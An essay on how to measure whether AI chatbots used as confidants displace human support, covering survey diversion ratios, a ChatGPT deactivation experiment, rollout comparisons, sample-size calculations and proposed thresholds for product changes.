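Reminders could still make some people confide less, since people in the experiments on listening felt less heard or wrote less when they knew an AI was replying. Those experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether people then tell a friend instead or tell nobody. For somebody with no one else to talk to, a repeated reminder that no human is there might just be unpleasant.

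The three-hour interval also limits what break reminders can do. In OpenAI's month-long trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would rarely, if ever, have appeared. Yerabati, who talked to her ChatGPT therapist for around four hours a day, might have seen one a day. But someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day can easily stop telling her husband about her troubles, and she would be unlikely to see a reminder.

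OpenAI suggests breaks during long sessions without following a three-hour rule. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. This ban doesn't depend on teenagers obeying a notice, but it may send some of them to another app.

Crisis referrals have a better rationale, because a hotline connects the user to a person. But a referral may achieve little by itself, as happened with Sophie Rottenberg. Under California's reporting rule, a conversation like hers could still add to the company's count of referrals.

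The feature that does the most to involve another person alerts a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but doesn't include any of the chat.

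This design handles false alarms sensibly, because a human checks each case before anyone is alerted. It also gives the user a chance to speak first, which may be better. But people have to sign up beforehand, and someone as ashamed as Rottenberg was might never do it. At launch, OpenAI cited expert guidance that social connection protects people from suicide, but gave no evidence that the alerts work. It would help to know how many users nominate a contact, how many alerts go out, and how often the contact then gets in touch.

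The feature also covers only self-harm, so a man who has stopped seeing his friends and talks to ChatGPT every evening won't trigger an alert if he never mentions suicide. That is probably right, since few people would accept software that reported their loneliness to a relative.

### Whom would they have asked instead?

Anthropic has come closest to acknowledging that all these figures leave out the support people get elsewhere. In its study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is almost certainly higher, because someone asking Claude about a job offer has no particular reason to mention that she has already asked her sister. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional, which suggests that Claude wasn't replacing a therapist in at least some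 of these conversations.

Anthropic says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed people's minds or who they would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, which would improve on labelling their chats.

Until companies do something like that, they can miss substitution even when it happens in their own products. Suppose a woman used to phone her sister whenever she argued with her husband, and now tells ChatGPT instead. She is polite, never says she loves it, and logs off after ten minutes feeling better. Only her sister might notice the change, because every reply might pass OpenAI's tests and California would have no referral to count.

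## Which measurements would show that human care is being lost?

To tell whether people are losing human care overall, researchers would need to compare how many of the things people tell an AI they also tell a person with how many they would have told a person if there had been no AI. Researchers can measure the first number with a survey, but they can only guess at the second unless they take the AI away from some people at random and see what they do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Users who lost access saw other people more and felt slightly less lonely, but the researchers didn't measure whether they confided in people more.

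### Asking whom people would have told

The simplest way to estimate the diversion ratio is to ask people, just after they confide in a chatbot, whom they would have told without it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers similar questions when two chains want to merge, and its *Good practice in the design and presentation of customer survey evidence* (2018) explains how to word them.

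In one case, interviewers in Ladbrokes betting shops asked customers what they would have done instead of visiting that day if the shop had been closed for six months for refurbishment. Asking about that day's visit tied the answer to a real decision, and specifying six months kept people from answering that they would come back later. Customers who would have gone to another Ladbrokes were then asked to imagine that all of them were closed.

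A chatbot could ask users, "If you hadn't been able to use any AI for the past six months, what would you have done about what you just described?" They could answer that they would have told someone, written it down, looked it up or kept it to themselves, or that they don't know. Those who would have told someone would then say whether that person was a friend, relative, professional or member of the clergy. The question has to rule out every AI because many ChatGPT users would otherwise say they would have used another chatbot, such as Gemini.

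Existing polls don't quite measure the loss of human care. BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* reports that 46% of British 16- to 24-year-olds have used AI instead of reaching out to a real person, 31% instead of a friend and 20% instead of a therapist. These shares are large, but they don't distinguish someone who did this once from someone who does it every night. The BACP is a professional body for counsellors and psychotherapists, so it has an interest in the findings.

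Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* asked 353 people whether they would have someone else to talk to if they could no longer use a chatbot. Three-quarters said yes and 17% said no. But these answers don't show whether people would have told that person about something like a panic attack if they hadn't had a chatbot.

Answers to a better question could still be wrong because people often misjudge what they would have done, which the CMA calls hypothetical bias. A man may like to think he would have told his wife about his debts when he would have kept quiet. The question could also change what he does next by reminding him that he could tell her. Companies should therefore ask only a small random sample of users, and compare how often those users later confide in someone with how often the rest do.

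A survey that samples conversations will also overrepresent the heaviest users, because they have more conversations. Companies should therefore publish the ratio both per confidence shared and per user.

### A net change of zero can hide losses

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company asks about 1,000 confidences, and users say that they would have told a person 230 of them and no person 690. For the other 80, they don't know. The CMA leaves out such "don't know" answers in its own worked example, which here gives a diversion ratio of 230 ÷ 920, or 25%. Applied to all 1,000 confidences, that means 250 would otherwise have gone to a person. (The true share could be anywhere from 23% to 31%, depending on what the undecided users would have done.)

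A month later, the company asks whether the users have told anyone.

| | Would otherwise have told a person | Would otherwise have told no person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to the AI | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Later told to a person too | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Never told to a person | 150 | 600 | 750 |

The AI has replaced a person for 150 confidences, but it has led to another 150 reaching someone who would never have heard them. The net change is the number that reached a person minus the number that would have done so anyway:

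250 − 250 = 0

With 150 confidences lost and 150 gained, people tell each other as much as they would have without the AI. But the lost confidences may have mattered more. Suppose 30 of them were about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner, while nearly all the gained ones were about annoying colleagues. Friends and therapists would hear as many confidences as before but not learn about 30 people in danger. So the survey also has to ask how serious each trouble was, for example whether anyone's safety was at risk.

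The net change also depends heavily on users' answers about what they would have done without the AI. If they would have told a person only 200 of the 1,000 confidences, the AI has added 50 to human conversation, but if they would have told a person 300, it has removed 50. A survey alone can't establish which is true, so companies shouldn't announce that their chatbot brings people together based on one.

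### Confidants, hours and secrets

Researchers should also ask the same people every few months whom they confide in and how much time they spend with others. Ueda and colleagues asked Americans roughly how many friends they feel close to, can confide in or can talk to about personal problems, and 14.8% said none. The short Lubben scale, which Zhao and colleagues used to measure social support, covers relatives as well as friends.

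These questions could detect people losing confidants over a year, but they may miss an earlier stage, when people still count a friend as a confidant but haven't told that friend anything personal in months. It would help to also ask how many times in the past week they told another person about something troubling them.

Hours with people are harder to remember, so Zhao and colleagues sent participants short daily surveys on how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. Daily surveys work well for a few weeks, but few people would put up with them for a year, so researchers could run them for one week every three months. The first week should come before people start using the chatbot. The Character.AI study surveyed participants about their time with people only at the end, so it couldn't show whether chatbot use or a change in that time came first.

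Many studies use loneliness as their main outcome, usually measured with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks people how often they feel, for example, that they lack companionship. Fang and colleagues used a version with eight questions. Loneliness matters, but it is a poor measure of lost care. If a man stops calling his brother because a chatbot comforts him, his loneliness score may improve even though he gets less care from his brother.

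A more direct measure is the share of confidences to AI that no one else knows about. Researchers could ask users a month after a conversation whether anyone else now knows, without asking what the secret is. Some people will still refuse to answer. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked Americans what they tell AI and not other people, one wrote about "the pain of my miscarriages", and another replied, in effect, that a survey was not the right place to write it down.

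This share could rise because people are telling an AI things they had always kept to themselves, which could be good, or because they have stopped telling their friends, which could be bad. The diversion question helps distinguish the two. The most worrying result would be an increase in secrets that people say they would once have told someone, especially someone who could have acted on them.

### Do people follow the AI's advice to talk to someone?

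Chatbots often suggest that users talk to a friend or a professional, and companies could find out how many do by sending a short message a week later asking whether they talked to anyone. Companies should send it by email as well as in the app, because someone who told her husband everything and stopped using the chatbot would never see a question inside the app.

Suppose a chatbot suggests to 1,000 users that they talk to someone, and 300 later say they did. The company might report that its chatbot sends 30% of these users to human help, but some of those 300 would have talked to someone anyway. If 260 of 1,000 similar users who got no suggestion also talked to someone, the suggestion made a difference to only 40 people. The company could measure this by randomly leaving out the suggestion in conversations about everyday troubles. It shouldn't leave out the suggestion when someone may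 be suicidal, but it could compare two ways of suggesting help.

To measure changes in professional care, researchers could start with Ueda and colleagues' question about changes in visits, but they should also ask it of people who don't use AI. With permission, they could also check appointment records to see whether clients finished a course of therapy as planned or stopped coming. Records would miss people who never booked a first appointment, so researchers would also need to follow people with symptoms who aren't yet in treatment.

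Clergy rarely keep such records, so congregations would have to start counting private conversations.

### Averages hide the people most at risk

Every measure should have separate results for heavy users, isolated people, young people and people with suicidal thoughts. If 95 of 100 users each talk to one more person a month and the other five, all heavy users, each talk to ten fewer, the average rises by almost half a person. A company that published only the average could report an improvement without showing the heavy users' losses.

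Random samples include few heavy users. Ueda and colleagues found 99 among the 1,805 adults they surveyed. A company can find far more in its own records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) tracked how about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode changed their use over three months. In a similar study, researchers could ask users whether they still confide in other people.

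Researchers who test 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect, on average, one to show an effect by chance, even if the chatbot affects nobody. They should therefore name the few groups that matter before they look at the results.

A study that follows suicidal users by name, rather than surveying them anonymously, also needs clinicians and an emergency plan, because researchers have to be ready to act if they learn that a participant is planning suicide. Participants should know about these arrangements before they join.

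### Taking the AI away

Random assignment is the most reliable way to find out what people would do without an AI. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. They reported contact with more people each day, and the gap widened over time. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group. General well-being and mood didn't change detectably.

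These results are surprising because most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. But practical questions can also give people a reason to talk to each other. While they couldn't ask an AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Among those who commented on changes in their social lives, about 8% mentioned turning to people in this way, while 42% reported little or no change.

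This trial is the best evidence so far that general chatbots displace some human contact. It is stronger evidence than earlier trials that added a few minutes of chatbot use a day, because it removed a habit people already had. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which is consistent with the effect building up over time.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants knew they were giving up AI, so they may have expected to feel better or made an effort to see people. They had to be willing to quit for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the most attached users. In the one-day group, 26% missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, and a small study that finds a smaller, barely statistically significant effect often overestimates it.

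The experiment also can't separate the effect of confiding in ChatGPT from the effects of its other uses. Someone who gives up AI may see more of their friends because they have more free time, as they might if they gave up television.

To study confiding, a company could withhold one feature instead of the whole chatbot, so that every user would still have its crisis protections. Memory is a good candidate, because a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce is easier to confide in than one that has to be told the whole story again. The company could turn memory off for a random 5% of new users, and outside researchers could then ask both groups how often they confide in people.

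### Rollouts, outages and age limits

When companies won't randomise, researchers can sometimes use the way a product reaches people. If a company releases memory in some countries months before others, researchers can compare how much people's confiding changes in each. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change among people who got the feature) − (change among people who didn't)

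Suppose people in the first countries confided in someone 6.0 times a month before the release and 5.4 times after it, while in countries where it had not yet been released, the average fell from 6.0 to 5.8.

(5.4 − 6.0) − (5.8 − 6.0) = −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4

On these invented numbers, memory cost people 0.4 confidences a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed it for 0.6.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the groups were changing by similar amounts beforehand. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) made this check when studying the release of web search to all ChatGPT users. It compared 429 households that had used only Gemini with 945 that had used ChatGPT without logging in, and found no sign that their trends had differed before the release.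 Afterwards, ChatGPT use rose, but searches on Google and similar sites didn't detectably fall.

Another check is to pretend that the release happened on other dates and see whether an "effect" appears then too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for the months after ChatGPT's launch and found that the change at the real launch was no larger than at the pretend ones. It also warns against using post counts to study later years, when Google had changed how it sends people to Reddit and more posts seemed to be machine-written. Post counts from online support groups would have the same problems.

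Chatbot outages are useful to study because users don't choose them. If ChatGPT went down one evening, researchers could check whether calls to crisis lines rose more than on a normal evening. But an outage of a few hours mostly shows what people do while they wait, and many would open another chatbot.

Bans last longer, but people get around them. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, notes that some Italians kept using it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If a ban led people who complied to confide in others ten more times a year, but 30% of users evaded it, the average increase across all users would be only seven.

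Age limits allow another comparison. After Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, researchers could have compared 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. But many young people leave school or home around 18, so researchers would also need to know how much the two groups differed before the ban. Some 17-year-olds will also have lied about their age.

These methods won't all give the same diversion ratio, even if each works perfectly. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows that the ratio depends on who stops using the product. A price rise drives away the people who value the product least, while an outage affects everyone. If a companion app raised its price, casual users might leave and confide more in their friends, while isolated users with nobody else to tell might stay. The price rise would then give a higher ratio than an outage, which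 would also cut off the isolated users.

### How many people does a study need?

Judging by research on social media, the effects are probably small, so the studies have to be large. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who gave it up for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. The experiments involved more than 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). Even with that many people, the Instagram result wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run, according to Reason (2025).

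Suppose a study aims to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. It should have 80% power, meaning that it would find a real difference of that size four times out of five, and it uses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large means recruiting four times as many people.

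| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 175 |
| 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

If a fifth of participants drop out, the study has to start with nearly 7,900 in each group. It can use fewer people if it has good measures of how they were doing beforehand or asks the same people several times.

Studying heavy users alone is much harder. If they are as common as in Ueda and colleagues' sample, researchers would have to screen about 230,000 adults to find 6,300 for each group. Only a company with millions of users could do that easily. But the effect on heavy users may well be larger, and detecting a difference of 0.2 would take only about 400 per group.

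### Objections to measuring

A company with a target to meet may improve the number without helping anyone. If it promised to lower its diversion ratio, it could encourage users to share trivial things that they would never have told anyone. In the earlier example, another 1,000 such confidences would cut the ratio from 25% to 12.5%, although people would still be losing the same 150 conversations. Companies should therefore publish the number of lost confidences as well as the ratio. Several measures are also harder to manipulate than one, especially if someone outside the company collects some of them.

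Privacy is a stronger objection. To learn whether a woman told her sister about an affair, a company has to find out something about her life outside the app, and many people would reasonably refuse. But a few thousand paid volunteers would be enough for many of these studies, and researchers can ask them whether they told anyone without asking whom they told or what they said. An independent university could hold the answers so that the company never sees them with names attached. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* analysed more than three million conversations without any person reading them, though some users may also object to a machine reading them. The remaining problem is that volunteers may be less secretive than other people.

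Companies may also not want to find out whether human care is being lost, because an app that earns more when people use it more could lose money by sending them back to their friends. Zhang and colleagues warn that time spent on an app can look like success while hiding the loss of human contact. The CMA has the same problem with companies that want to merge, whose surveys may favour the merger. It asks to see the questionnaire early, requests each respondent's answers as well as the summary, and may observe the interviews. AI companies could accept similar terms and agree to publish the results whatever they show.

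The hardest objection to treating less human contact as harm is that some people want less of it. A man who finds his family exhausting may be happier talking to Replika, and a researcher who counts each missed phone call as harm would be imposing her own idea of a good life. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companions might particularly help people who face barriers to social life, such as disability. Many users also reject the idea that they have to choose between AI and people. One Replika user quoted in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described the app as "more like a complement than a competition".

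But people can't always tell how a habit is changing them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which draws on interviews with young adults, suggests that an AI partner that is always available and asks for nothing may make human relationships feel like too much work. Someone might then prefer the AI because using it has made them less able to put up with the demands of other people.

Researchers could help distinguish a considered choice from a habit by paying people to stop confiding in AI for a month, then asking whether they want to go back to it as before. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had given up AI for two weeks later reported using it less than the one-day group did, but the usage records some participants shared showed no significant difference. If people return to the AI after a break and are still glad a year later, companies should respect that, but they should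 still count the lost contact because the user's family and friends didn't choose it.

### When should a company change its product?

Companies can collect some of these measures, including the diversion question and whether users follow through on a suggestion, but they shouldn't be the only ones to analyse the answers. Outside researchers are needed to measure what happens away from the app, such as visits to therapists and time with friends, and to study people who have stopped using it. They should also run the studies of suicidal users, with clinicians.

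The company and the researchers should agree before a study starts on which results would lead to a change. Any threshold is a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable to begin with:

| Result | Who should collect it | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| In a randomised test, a feature makes people confide in others at least 5% less often | Outside researchers, with the company randomising | Withdraw or redesign the feature, then test it again |
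| Among suicidal users, a feature lowers the share who have told a person | Outside researchers with clinicians | Turn the feature off for these users while the study continues |
| Suggestions to talk to someone make no difference | The company, with an outside check | Try something more direct, such as an offer to help write the message |
| People say they would have told a person more than 25% of their serious troubles | The company, with outsiders analysing the answers | Run an experiment to find out how many they really keep from people |
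| Clients who use AI heavily break off therapy more often than similar clients | Outside researchers, from appointment records | Test whether reminders to tell the therapist reduce the gap |

The 5% threshold is small enough to catch a loss early and large enough for a study to detect. If people confide in someone six times a month on average, with a standard deviation of six, a 5% fall is 0.3 times a month, or 0.05 standard deviations. A study with 6,300 people in each group would probably detect that. The company should act only if the result is also statistically significant, or it will keep withdrawing features in response to chance variation.

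For suicidal users, the company that runs the AI confidant should act on weaker evidence that human care is being lost. A study may never include enough of these users to meet the usual standard of proof, and turning off the AI's memory for a few months would harm them much less than losing the one friend who knew they were suicidal.
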